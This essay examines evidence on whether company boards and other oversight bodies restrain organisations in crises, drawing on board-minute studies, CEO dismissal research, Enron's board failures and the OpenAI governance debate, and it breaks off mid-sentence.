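# Do independent oversight bodies act when a crisis comes? The record of company boards, ethics committees, review boards, Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI

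## The claim that oversight bodies fail under pressure, and how to test it

An independent oversight body is a group of people whose job is to check an organisation and who do not work for its management. Examples include the outside members of a company's board of directors, the committees that must approve medical research before it starts, the experts who monitor the accumulating results of a drug trial, the ethics committees of many hospitals, and the Oversight Board that rules on what Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram.

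People often claim that oversight bodies give way in a crisis. Writers on company boards have made versions of this claim for more than half a century. It became popular in the field of artificial intelligence after November 2023, when the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, who was reinstated five days later.

The strong form of the claim is that oversight bodies never constrain an organisation when it matters, and one good counterexample is enough to disprove it. The weak form is that they usually do not. This is a claim about a rate, so judging it requires knowing how many bodies have faced a crisis.

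Testing the claim requires definitions of "constrain" and "crisis". To constrain an organisation is to make it do something it would otherwise not have done, or to stop it from doing something it wanted to do. A crisis is a situation in which restraint would require the organisation to give up a great deal and someone must decide within days or weeks. If "crisis" is defined loosely, no evidence can refute the strong form of the claim, because whenever an oversight body prevails, its critics can reply that the matter can't have been very important.

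### Who has made the claim

Robert Townsend, a former head of the car-rental company Avis, came close to the strong form of this claim in 1970. In "Directors, board of", a chapter of his book *Up the Organization*, he wrote that big companies have "non-boards" and that he had never heard a suggestion from a director that produced a result. His account is one man's testimony about huge, successful companies. He distinguished these from established firms in enough trouble to be ready for change, so it is weak evidence about crises.

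The AI version of the claim dates from the week of the OpenAI dismissal. Ezra Klein wrote in a *New York Times* column that the company's board was supposed to be able to push an off button, but "there is no off button", because the business could re-form elsewhere (reproduced on a City University of New York blog in Tony, 2023, *Ezra Klein on AI*). Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, drew a related lesson from the episode in an interview for GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*. She said that companies alone are not the legitimate or fittest party to govern powerful AI. Her claim is about who should hold the power, and a reader can accept it while still thinking that boards sometimes restrain companies.

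*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues from the OpenAI case that governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" to keep companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to their social missions. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon such missions. Boards put profit first because they fear that a less scrupulous bidder will buy the company and believe they owe shareholders the highest price. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to limit shareholder pressure. According to the article, they still face pressure from "superstakeholders", people and firms with large stakes in future profits, such as employees with equity and the technology companies that supply money and computing. The article explains the mechanism, which Klein's column only sketches. But its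 detailed discussion is more cautious than its main thesis, calling the drift likely and leaving open whether Anthropic will hold to its mission.

Academic support for the weak form starts with Myles Mace of Harvard Business School, who reported in *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) that the typical board takes no part in setting objectives, strategies and policies. Henke (1986), in *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning*, studied the boards of more than 225 American firms. Most of the chairmen told him the same thing about strategic planning, but he found that their practice contradicted them. Boards can evidently do more than their own chairmen report, so a board's reputation may not accurately reflect its conduct. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, is gentler in *The Board as Bee*, where he writes that boards often have "more status than substance" and only one role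 of real consequence, a rather limited one, in control.

The economist Michael Jensen made this claim about company boards in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, which he gave in January 1993 as president of the American Finance Association. He listed four forces that can correct a badly run company: the capital markets, the legal and regulatory system, the markets for its products and inputs, and its internal controls, headed by the board. He concluded that internal controls "react too late" and take too long to bring about major change. His prime example was General Motors, whose board removed the chief executive, Robert Stempel, in 1992. By then the company had reported losses of $6.5 billion for 1990 and 1991 and, by Jensen's estimate, had wasted more than $100 billion of investment value over the preceding eleven years.

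Jensen argued that boards tend to be inactive until a crisis forces them to act, which is nearly the reverse of the claim he is sometimes cited for, that boards collapse in a crisis. At General Motors, losses pushed the board towards acting, since by 1992 few people outside the company would have defended the status quo. In the crises that worry critics of AI companies, financial incentives and staff push against restraint. A record of boards dismissing failing executives, or of boards acting slowly, therefore does not show whether boards can stop a profitable project.

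There is also direct evidence against the strong form of the claim. According to the literature review in *Affiliated Directors*, a study of who sits on the boards of large American companies, researchers have generally found that outside directors do intervene in "crises". However, Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) cite a 1998 meta-analysis that found no relation between a company's performance and the independence of its board. That result is evidence against the idea that independent directors make companies richer, but it bears less on whether they can say no, because restraining a company may reduce its profits.

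Recent writing on AI ethics boards mostly avoids both forms of the claim. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list failures at Google and at Axon, a police-equipment maker. They also credit an internal committee at the AI company DeepMind with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, relying on DeepMind's own account. They conclude that an ethics board is one more layer of defence, whose value depends mostly on its members and on their willingness and ability to pursue its mission.

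### Who appoints the overseers, and who has to obey them

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This definition includes employee committees, which are not independent because management can disband them at will. Even outside bodies are usually created by the organisation they check. Axon's board of directors appointed the first members of the company's ethics board, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel costs. Meta put more distance between itself and its Oversight Board. It pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts the board's members, but Meta still appoints the trustees.

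Company directors, by contrast, are elected by shareholders, and they hire, pay and can dismiss the chief executive. Their weak point is information, because, as Jensen observed, the chief executive almost always sets the board's agenda and decides what it sees.

Some people call the organisation a body oversees its "principal", because the organisation tends to create and pay the body. Economists use the word for the party a board protects, rather than the party it checks. In agency theory, which Stulz (2025), in *The lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls the cornerstone of modern corporate finance, a principal is someone who engages another person, the agent, to act for them. Shareholders are the principals, managers are their agents, and the board watches the managers for the shareholders. "The organisation it oversees" is longer than "principal" but avoids this ambiguity.

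Oversight bodies differ as much in what they can demand as in who pays them. A binding decision is one the organisation must carry out under the law, a contract or its own published rules. A recommendation is advice it may decline, though it sometimes has a duty to respond. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on people, can refuse or suspend a study. A data monitoring committee, which sees a clinical trial's results as they accumulate, can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial. Hospital ethics committees mostly advise, though in some places they decide disputes over treatment.

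Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that defies a binding decision by its ethics board faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and expected many companies to oppose creating another. Members of an advisory board still have some leverage, because they can publish their advice or resign in protest, and employees may threaten to leave with them.

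### Five questions and four outcomes

"The board failed" can describe very different events. Five questions separate them:

1. Did the body know in time?
2. Could it bind the organisation?
3. Did it use the power it had?
4. Did the organisation comply?
5. Did the result last?

An oversight body that never learned of a danger needed better information, and braver members would not have helped. Managers can withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. Jensen retells how John Hanley, a retired head of the chemicals company Monsanto, agreed to join a board on condition that he could meet its lawyer and outside accountants. At the first board dinner, the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed unsure whether he was there as a director or as the chief executive. Hanley quit within about a year.

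An oversight body may fail to use a power because of its rules, as well as because its members are afraid to act. Rules favour inaction if they require a very large majority for any decision, or allow an urgent meeting only when the company asks for one. Whether an organisation complies with a decision and whether the decision lasts are also separate questions, because the organisation may obey at first and then replace the body's members or bring the same plan back under another name.

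Every case ends in one of four ways: the body did not act; it acted, but someone reversed its decision; it prevailed in the single case but the practice went on, as when a committee halts one study and the laboratory continues others like it; or it acted and the result held. Which outcome a case is assigned depends partly on when one looks, since a slow erosion over three years may go unnoticed, unlike a reversal within a week.

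The General Motors case shows why the questions need separate answers. Jensen counted it as a failure of governance. The directors had binding power and used it to remove Stempel, so they failed only on timing. Someone who looked only at the dismissal would count the case as a success.

### Why scandals mislead

Suppose that 100 oversight bodies each face a crisis, and that 60 quietly restrain the organisation while 40 give way in public. The failure rate is 40 per cent, but an observer who learns about oversight from scandals sees only the 40 failures and concludes that such bodies always fail.

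If 90 cases ended in restraint and 10 in failure, the observer would still see only failures. The failure rate among visible cases stays at 100 per cent whatever the real rate is, so counting more scandals does not help. It helps only a little if a few successes become public. With the original 60 quiet restraints and 40 failures, if reporters heard of 5 of the restraints, the visible record would hold 45 cases, and 40 of them, or 89 per cent, would be failures.

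Hambrick and colleagues note that shareholders typically cannot observe directors monitoring a company, while failures of governance are overt. When a board talks managers out of a project, for example, it doesn't make the news. Much of the writing on the subject therefore starts with disasters. *The heavy cost of boardroom disasters* (2023) uses them to explain why boards fail to act as independent guardians. Studying disasters is a good way to learn how boards fail, but it cannot show how often they do.

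A lack of reported failures doesn't prove that oversight worked either, because some bodies give way and nobody ever finds out. Those cases are as hidden as the ones in which a body quietly restrained its organization. Selection can also make a record look better than it is. Jensen measured what 432 large companies had gained from their investments in the 1980s, and warned that his results looked too good because the sample left out companies that had failed during the decade.

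The opposite error is to credit a body with restraint that management had already chosen. If managers had decided to hold back before the body met in 25 of the 60 quiet restraints, those 25 would not be evidence of its power. That would leave 75 cases in which the managers wanted to press on, and the body stopped them in 35, or 47 per cent. The weak form of the claim, which was false on the raw count, would then be narrowly true.

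Jensen avoided this error in the case of General Electric, which shed 104,000 of its 402,000 jobs between 1980 and 1990 with no outside threat forcing it to. He saw little evidence that its governance was responsible and credited the chief executive, Jack Welch. He was less strict with Sealed Air, which he listed among the successes of internal control even though, by Jensen's own account, its chief executive had seen the need for change and engineered it himself.

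Managers may also drop a plan because they expect the overseers to refuse it, in which case the body has constrained them without acting. Telling these situations apart requires evidence of what the managers intended before the body spoke, such as a draft plan, an internal message, or minutes that record a proposal and its withdrawal. Later statements are weaker evidence, since by then managers and overseers both have reasons to describe the restraint as their own idea.

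## How often company boards say no: minutes, votes, dismissals and resignations

Outsiders almost never see the minutes of company boards. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses minutes from Israel, where the government holds shares in 34 business companies. Eleven of these, nine of them wholly state-owned, provided complete minutes for one year between 2007 and 2009. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and run to 4,758 pages. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items by hand, noting for each whether the directors made a decision or only heard an update, how many options they had, and whether they followed the chief executive.

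The directors nearly always approved management's proposals. They rejected 0.9 per cent outright and another 1.5 per cent in part, or about one in forty. The working paper's abstract gives 3.3 per cent, but that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The published version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), gives 2.5 per cent. In 99 per cent of decisions the directors saw only one proposal. They refused 1 per cent of proposals on business matters and 4.5 per cent of those on personnel and benefits. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive negotiated with the candidates, picked one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

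In 63 per cent of meetings, directors on the same boards asked for more information, changed or initiated something, or voted against the chief executive. Most of this activity concerned audits, contracts and staff. One board spent two meetings deciding which employees should get a company car, and wrote a new policy on it.

Vote counts can miss disagreements between boards and chief executives. At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's annual budget needed large cuts. One board sent the budget back and told him to produce another. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved his original budget. In the data, the second board counts as having agreed with its chief executive, although it knew of the problem, had the power to overrule him, and dropped the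 matter when he objected.

The Israeli figures may not apply to other companies. Ministers appoint the directors, who earn between $185 and $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active. The minutes also leave out whatever directors and executives settle by telephone beforehand. The researchers studied an ordinary year at each company, so 2.5 per cent is a base rate for routine decisions, and nobody has a comparable figure for crises.

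### When the votes are public

China offers a much larger sample, though of a different kind. Since 2004 its listed companies have had to publish the votes of their independent directors, who are board members with no executive role and no material tie to management. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected all 859 proposals, from 609 meetings, on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained between 2004 and 2012. They estimate that such dissent occurred at about 0.6 per cent of board meetings and at 3 per cent of listed companies in a given year. In 597 cases only one director dissented.

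The companies passed 92 per cent of these proposals anyway, which is unsurprising, since independent directors typically held three of nine seats. The other 8 per cent amount to roughly 70 blocked proposals in nine years, on a stock market that had almost 2,500 companies by the end of that period.

Dissent stopped very few proposals, but it had more effect by alerting people outside the company. Press coverage rose sharply, the share price fell by 2 to 2.6 per cent on average around the announcement, and banks cut their lending in the following years. The securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. Jiang and colleagues call this "passive monitoring", a term they take from the economist Jean Tirole: the director cannot change the plan but can warn those who have power over the company. This depends on the rule that directors' votes must be disclosed. American companies do not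 have to publish them, so a lone dissenter there does not warn outsiders unless he or she also resigns or talks.

Jiang and colleagues studied which directors dissent by comparing those who voted on the same proposal, so that differences between companies could not distort the result. Lawyers objected most often, and directors who were younger, had more press mentions or held more seats on other boards also objected more than their colleagues. Chief executives and chairmen of other companies objected least, along with directors who had a personal link to the company's leadership, such as the same home province or a shared former employer. Chinese law allows an independent director two terms. Directors in their first term, who still needed reappointment, had odds of dissenting about a fifth lower than those in their second.

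Directors had reason to be careful about dissenting. Companies reappointed 44.6 per cent of dissenters, against 55.6 per cent of non-dissenters, and 10.7 per cent of dissenters left before their term ended, against 7.1 per cent of the others. But dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years, and regulators were less likely to punish them if the company turned out to have broken the rules.

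Researchers disagree about whether the gains outweigh the losses. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese boards, found that vigilant directors tend to lose directorships and that the market does not reward them in the long run. The threat of punishment may motivate directors more dependably. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that independent directors in China became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised a fellow director in their network for negligence, and that the effect lasted.

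### Why estimates of dismissal differ

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, found that boards seldom use it. He read the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of every chief executive's departure from 1970 to 2006 among the large American companies in *Forbes*'s annual pay survey. He counted a departure as forced if the report called it a dismissal, or if the case was unclear and the chief executive had not died, fallen ill or taken another post. On this count, boards fired about 2 per cent of chief executives a year, as The Fiscal Times reported in *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011).

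To judge whether 2 per cent is low, Taylor built a model of how often boards should dismiss chief executives. In the model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability over time and weigh the gain from a replacement against the cost of making the change. He then worked out how high that cost would have to be for directors to fire as rarely as they do. In his summary of the paper, he put it at $200 million or more. In The Fiscal Times, he put it at about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company, such as severance pay and disruption. He called the rest entrenchment, which covers the stress of a dismissal for directors, the loss of an ally, or indifference to shareholders. The model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would fire 13 per cent of chief executives a year.

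However, Taylor found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors have more public reputation to lose. He also notes that shareholders may knowingly accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive, in which case some entrenchment benefits shareholders.

In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) dispute the usual way of counting dismissals. Companies do not have to say why a chief executive left, and both the company and the executive usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down", but a regulatory filing the next day described a termination without cause (exechange, *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, 2025). Researchers therefore classify departures by rules that combine press reports, the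 length of notice and the executive's age, and the usual rules count almost anyone over 60 as retired.

Jenter and Lewellen dropped the attempt to sort departures one by one. They looked at 23,399 years of chief executives' service at American companies between 1993 and 2011, which included 2,727 departures, and ranked the company-years by share performance relative to the industry. In the best tenth, 7.7 per cent of chief executives left each year. Since nobody fires a chief executive for excellent results, they treated this as the rate at which people leave for unrelated reasons, at any level of performance. In the worst tenth, 18.7 per cent left. The part that poor performance explains is

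(P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

where P is the departure rate at a given level of performance and P₀ is the rate in the best tenth. The denominator allows for people who would have left that year anyway. For the worst tenth this gives (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12 per cent a year.

Averaged over all levels of performance, the result is 4.4 per cent a year, or 38 per cent of all departures. A second method gives 6.4 per cent a year, or 55 per cent of departures. It lets the effect of performance fade out gradually and does not assume that the effect is zero in the best tenth.

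Taylor's 2 per cent is a share of all chief executives in a year, while Jenter and Lewellen's 55 per cent is a share of those who left, so comparing them directly exaggerates the gap. As a yearly share of all chief executives, Jenter and Lewellen's figure is 4.4 to 6.4 per cent. Part of the remaining gap comes from the companies and the period. When Jenter and Lewellen applied the usual press-and-age rules to their own data, they counted 619 forced departures, about 3 per cent a year. The rest comes from departures that the rules call voluntary. These were twice as common at the worst-performing companies (13.7 per cent a year) as at the best (6.8 per cent), which is hard to explain if they were really voluntary.

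Some apparently voluntary departures were surely forced. In a clear example from the Israeli minutes, a young chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running the company, and when the operating figures deteriorated he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he should go, and some of them told him so. He found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. At least two of the four changes of chief executive in that sample looked voluntary from outside, although the board had forced them.

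But Jenter and Lewellen's figure also includes chief executives who left after bad results without any prompting from directors, and it leaves out dismissals over personal scandals. It measures how often failure ends a chief executive's tenure, and we don't know how many of those departures the board caused. Boards probably push out somewhat more than the 2 or 3 per cent of chief executives a year that press reports reveal. If so, Taylor's model exaggerates how reluctant boards are to dismiss them, because he fitted it to the lower count.

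A dismissal is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. A board judging a chief executive's own performance would discount shocks that hit the whole industry. *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) examined 3,365 departures from 1993 to 2009 and found that boards do this only partly. A fall in the industry's performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubles the chance of dismissal. Jenter and Kanaan acknowledge that studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found that boards did discount such shocks. Their result implies that boards dismiss some chief executives for bad luck, and that chief executives in booming industries are safer than their own records would justify.

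### Do more independent boards act differently?

Companies choose their own directors, so comparing independent boards with others cannot show whether independence makes a board more likely to fire its chief executive. Trouble at a company may lead it both to bring in outside directors and to fire its chief executive. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) avoids this problem by using rules that the two main American stock exchanges, the NYSE and NASDAQ, adopted in 2003 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and set independence standards for the committee that nominates new directors.

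Some companies already met these standards and others had to change. For each group, Guo and Masulis estimated how strongly poor performance raised the chance of a forced departure before and after the rules, then compared the changes in the two groups. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all companies alike, such as a harsher public mood after the scandals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at companies that had to change, poor performance added 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of dismissal before the rules and 5 points after them. At companies already in compliance, it added 4 points before and 5 after. The link strengthened by 3 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, so the estimated effect of the rules is the difference, 2 points.

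The result went in that direction. *Board Structure and Monitoring* reports that dismissals became significantly more sensitive to performance at the companies that had to change than at those that did not. A fully independent nominating committee mattered even where the board already had an independent majority, and it mattered more where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. The inference holds only if dismissals in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which nobody can observe directly. Even so, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of boards, and it suggests that who picks the overseers affects what they do. As at General Motors, though, these directors were removing executives after poor results, which is little guide to whether they would stop a profitable project.

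### Directors who leave

A director who cannot win a vote can resign. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, found that companies whose independent directors left unexpectedly went on to have worse share and operating performance. These companies also made worse acquisitions and were more likely to restate their earnings, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer an extreme fall in the share price. Their share prices dropped when the departure became known, so investors seem to have read it as a bad sign.

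Bad outcomes may follow a director's departure because management has lost a watchful director, or because the director saw trouble coming and got out. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this by looking at directors who had died. The timing of a death has nothing to do with the company's prospects, so if losing a director did the damage, the same bad outcomes should follow deaths. The evidence fitted the second explanation better. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Gocek, 2017), a digest for investment professionals, also concludes that directors leave in anticipation of trouble and do not cause it.

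At least some of the directors who left apparently knew or suspected enough to worry while they were still on the board, when there may still have been time to act. The data cannot show whether they had argued and lost, or had said nothing and protected their reputations. Either way, the company lost the person most inclined to object, and investors got a warning without an explanation.

### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

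Forced departures of chief executives appear to have become more common. Exechange, a research firm, tracks chief executives who leave companies in the Russell 3000, an index of roughly 3,000 American companies. It scores each departure from 0 to 10 on signs of pressure, such as short notice, an unexplained exit or a weak share price, and counts those scoring 8 or more as forced. By this measure, 39.8 per cent of departures in 2025 were forced, close to the record of 41.6 per cent in 2024 and more than double the 18.7 per cent of 2017.

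These figures are again shares of departures. The 2024 figure is 134 people, or about 4.5 per cent of the companies in the index, and the 2017 figure is 48 people, or 1.6 per cent. The rise is too big to dismiss, but the level is not directly comparable with Taylor's, because exechange counts a poor share price as evidence that a departure was forced and he did not.

Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most since 2010. But that is about 11 per cent of the index, roughly the average that Jenter and Lewellen found for similar companies between 1993 and 2011. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 101 departures from the largest listed companies worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the fewest in any first half in its nine years. The index includes ordinary retirements, and most of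 the drop came from Japan.

Some of the pressure on boards comes from activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to push for changes. Their campaigns preceded the exit of 27 chief executives in 2024 and of another 25 in 2025, by early October, according to Barclays figures reported by Fortune (2025). Jenter and Lewellen's older data show that around the time of an activist campaign, a smaller fall in performance was enough to end a chief executive's tenure. The directors did use their power in such cases, but it is doubtful that they would have acted, or acted when they did, if a large shareholder had not demanded it.

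### Is rare dissent a sign of weakness?

A refusal rate of 2.5 per cent could mean that directors approve whatever management brings them. It could also mean that managers change or drop proposals they expect directors to refuse before the board sees them, which is called anticipatory compliance. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

Jiang and colleagues offer the best available evidence that managers anticipate objections. When directors vote on the same proposal, those in their second term are more likely to object. If managers brought the same sort of proposals to every board, companies with more second-term directors should therefore see more dissent. But in comparisons across companies, the pattern vanished and even reversed slightly. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to managers holding back bad proposals when they face directors who are ready to object. That is plausible,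 but there are other possible explanations. For example, companies in trouble may replace their directors more often, which would put first-term directors where there is most to object to.

Directors can also adjust to what they expect from management, as the Israeli directors did with the chief executive when they gave up on the budget cuts. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed in discussion, but that those in the minority often voted with the majority. Before a unanimous vote, then, management may have softened the proposal to satisfy directors, or directors may have dropped an objection in deference to management.

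Managers adjust in advance only if they believe the directors would refuse. In routine business they lose little by assuming so. When a very valuable project has to go ahead this week, they have much more reason to test whether the directors will refuse, and directors known for being firm on small matters may give way. None of these studies measures how often such directors hold firm.

Two more of the Israeli companies show why ordinary cases are hard to interpret. Both boards approved expensive early-retirement plans, so a count of how often directors agree with the chief executive would treat them the same. At one company, the chief executive gave a single total cost without his assumptions, and the directors approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the chief executive supplied a detailed breakdown when asked, but the directors also wanted to know which employees would qualify and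 whom the company would hire to replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, once they had the answers.

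## Enron and Boeing: two boards that did not stop the company

In June 1999 the directors of Enron, an American energy company, spent part of a one-hour telephone meeting approving an arrangement that helped to bankrupt the company two and a half years later. After a fatal crash of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in October 2018, Boeing's directors left management to judge whether the plane was safe, and a second fatal crash followed in March 2019. Both boards had the power to overrule management. Enron's directors heard about many of the risks and approved them, while Boeing's had no regular way of hearing about safety.

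Two investigations examined Enron's board within months of the bankruptcy. Acting for the board, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined the finance chief's private deals in *Report of Investigation*. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, so he took no part in judging the directors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 past and present directors for *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) and reached harsher conclusions.

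### The conflict of interest that Enron's directors approved

Enron had expanded from pipelines and power plants into energy trading, which required a good credit rating. Managers therefore tried to keep debts and losses out of the company's accounts, often by dealing with separate entities whose accounts Enron did not have to combine with its own. In June 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run one of these entities himself, a partnership called LJM1.

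This put Fastow on both sides of the deals. He knew which assets Enron wanted to sell and how badly, and he would profit if his partnership got them cheaply. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with the company, unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would do no harm. Kenneth Lay, who was both chairman and chief executive, made the exception and asked the board to ratify it, although company rules did not require the board's approval.

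The idea of asking the directors may have come from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In an internal email, one of its accountants asked why "any director in his or her right mind" would approve the scheme. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, agreed that it was a bad idea but replied that Andersen would insist on the board's approval. Several directors, in turn, later told investigators that they had counted on Andersen to review the deals.

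Directors received the proposal by fax three days before the meeting, and the finance committee did not review it first, as it usually would have. In the same hour the board dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a Middle Eastern power plant. The quarter ended two days after the meeting, and managers wanted LJM1 to protect Enron's profits from a fall in one volatile stock.

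In October 1999 the finance committee discussed a second partnership, LJM2, in a 90-minute meeting, and the board approved it the next day with another exemption for Fastow. The day after the approval, the bank marketing LJM2 released its offer document to investors, so Fastow had evidently expected the board to agree. The document named two more Enron finance officers as principals, neither of whom had an exemption, and advertised their inside knowledge of Enron. One director received a copy in the post and threw it away unread. A year later the board granted a third exemption, for a partnership that never started.

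### How the controls failed

The directors attached conditions. The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, had to approve every deal between Enron and LJM2, and the board's audit committee had to review the deals once a year. In October 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was approving them as well. The committee added a quarterly review and asked the compensation committee to find out what Fastow was earning.

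None of these conditions worked as the directors expected. Causey mainly checked that the right people had signed, and Buy looked only at Enron's risk. The approval forms came with the compliance boxes already ticked. Skilling later testified that he had never been required to approve the deals. In at least 13 transactions, the people negotiating for Enron worked under Fastow.

The directors' own reviews were cursory. For its first annual review, the audit committee received a single page listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent at most half an hour on it. Its members never asked to see the approval form for any deal, though the forms were typically only a few pages long. The finance committee carried out one of its quarterly reviews and then stopped. When no report arrived for the next meeting, Winokur assumed there had been no deals.

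The compensation committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked a staff member for the outside income of all senior officers. He did not name Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. She did not supply the figures, and he let the matter drop. In October 2001, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made millions from the partnerships, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him and learned that the total was $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

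The controls might not have been enough even if managers had followed them. They were meant to make sure that Enron got a fair price, but Powers and colleagues concluded that in many of the deals it was unclear whether anyone was really buying or selling anything. The most damaging were the Raptors, four deals set up in 2000 that Enron presented as hedges, which are agreements under which someone else covers the loss if an investment falls in value. For each Raptor, LJM2 put $30 million into a new entity and took out about $40 million within six months. The entity's remaining assets were almost entirely Enron's own stock and contracts to buy it, or warrants in a related company.

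Enron was therefore insuring itself. If its investments and its share price fell together, the Raptors could not pay. By 2001 this was happening. Until then the Raptors had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's reported profits.

The finance committee had much of this information when it considered the first Raptor in May 2000. The company secretary noted at the meeting that the deal "does not transfer economic risk", only the volatility of reported profit. The presentation listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. The directors approved this deal and two more.

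### The directors' defence

All 13 directors who spoke to the Senate subcommittee denied that the board had failed. They said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and the company's lawyers, Vinson & Elkins, and that nobody could blame them for problems that others had concealed. Winokur called being a director a part-time job with limits.

Part of this defence is true. Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18 per cent, and five months later he showed his own investors a projection of 51 per cent. Causey's lists omitted some of the deals, including ones in which Enron had bought back assets it had just sold. Nobody told the directors about the fourth Raptor when managers created it, or told them that Enron had propped up the Raptors in March 2001 with some $800 million of contracts for its own stock. In February 2001 a group of Andersen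 partners discussed their worries about Fastow's conflict of interest, but two of them apparently did not mention these worries when they met the audit committee a week later.

The subcommittee replied that the directors knew enough to ask about what they had not been told. Andersen had told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting practices would "push limits", and it gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. A later list of deals included all four Raptors, but the directors, who thought there were only three, did not ask about the fourth. Powers and colleagues call the controls a genuine effort and do not fault the board for acting without information that managers withheld, but they fault it for not demanding more. They also think the board should never have approved a conflict of interest that needed so many controls.

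It is hard to know how much the directors' own interests contributed. They earned about $350,000 a year in cash and stock, more than twice the average at large American companies, and a majority of the outside directors had other financial links with Enron. One received $493,914 for consulting work in 2000, and Enron and Lay gave nearly $600,000 over five years to a cancer centre that two directors had led. But the directors said they could recall anyone dissenting only twice in many years, and directors with no such links voted the same way.

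### The August 2001 warning

Skilling, by then the chief executive, resigned unexpectedly on 14 August 2001. The next day Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, wrote to Lay that she feared the company would "implode" in accounting scandals, and singled out the Raptors. She then met him for about an hour. Lay and Enron's general counsel asked Vinson & Elkins to investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the partnership deals and Watkins had objected to using it for that reason.

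Lay's general counsel and the law firm agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. Powers and colleagues later found the most serious problems by doing both. The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners, most of whom had a stake in the outcome. They reported that the facts did not justify a wider investigation, but warned of "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of litigation.

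The outside directors heard about the letter in October, when it was described to them as the work of an anonymous employee. According to the directors, nobody mentioned that it concerned the Raptors. They did not ask to read it or ask who had written it. At the same meeting, managers told them that closing the Raptors would cost about $800 million, and most left thinking that the company was on track. Eight days later Enron announced a large loss on the Raptors and a $1.2 billion reduction in its shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

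A proper investigation of the warning would have come too late to prevent the losses, because by August all the Raptor deals were complete and only their closure remained. It might have led to an earlier and more honest disclosure. The directors' best opportunity was in 1999, when Lay asked them to decide on the exemption and they could have refused it. In October 2000 they could still have approved further deals only after seeing what Fastow earned.

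Enron is therefore only partly a case of a board giving way in a crisis. The directors made their worst decisions when the company looked healthy and refusing would have done it little harm beyond making its accounts look worse. When the crisis came, they put Fastow on leave the day after he told them how much he had earned, and they met almost daily for weeks.

### The duty to monitor

American company law generally protects directors who make bad decisions in good faith. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, recognises a separate duty to monitor the company. This duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments. The judge approved a modest settlement and explained when directors might be liable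 for what they had failed to notice.

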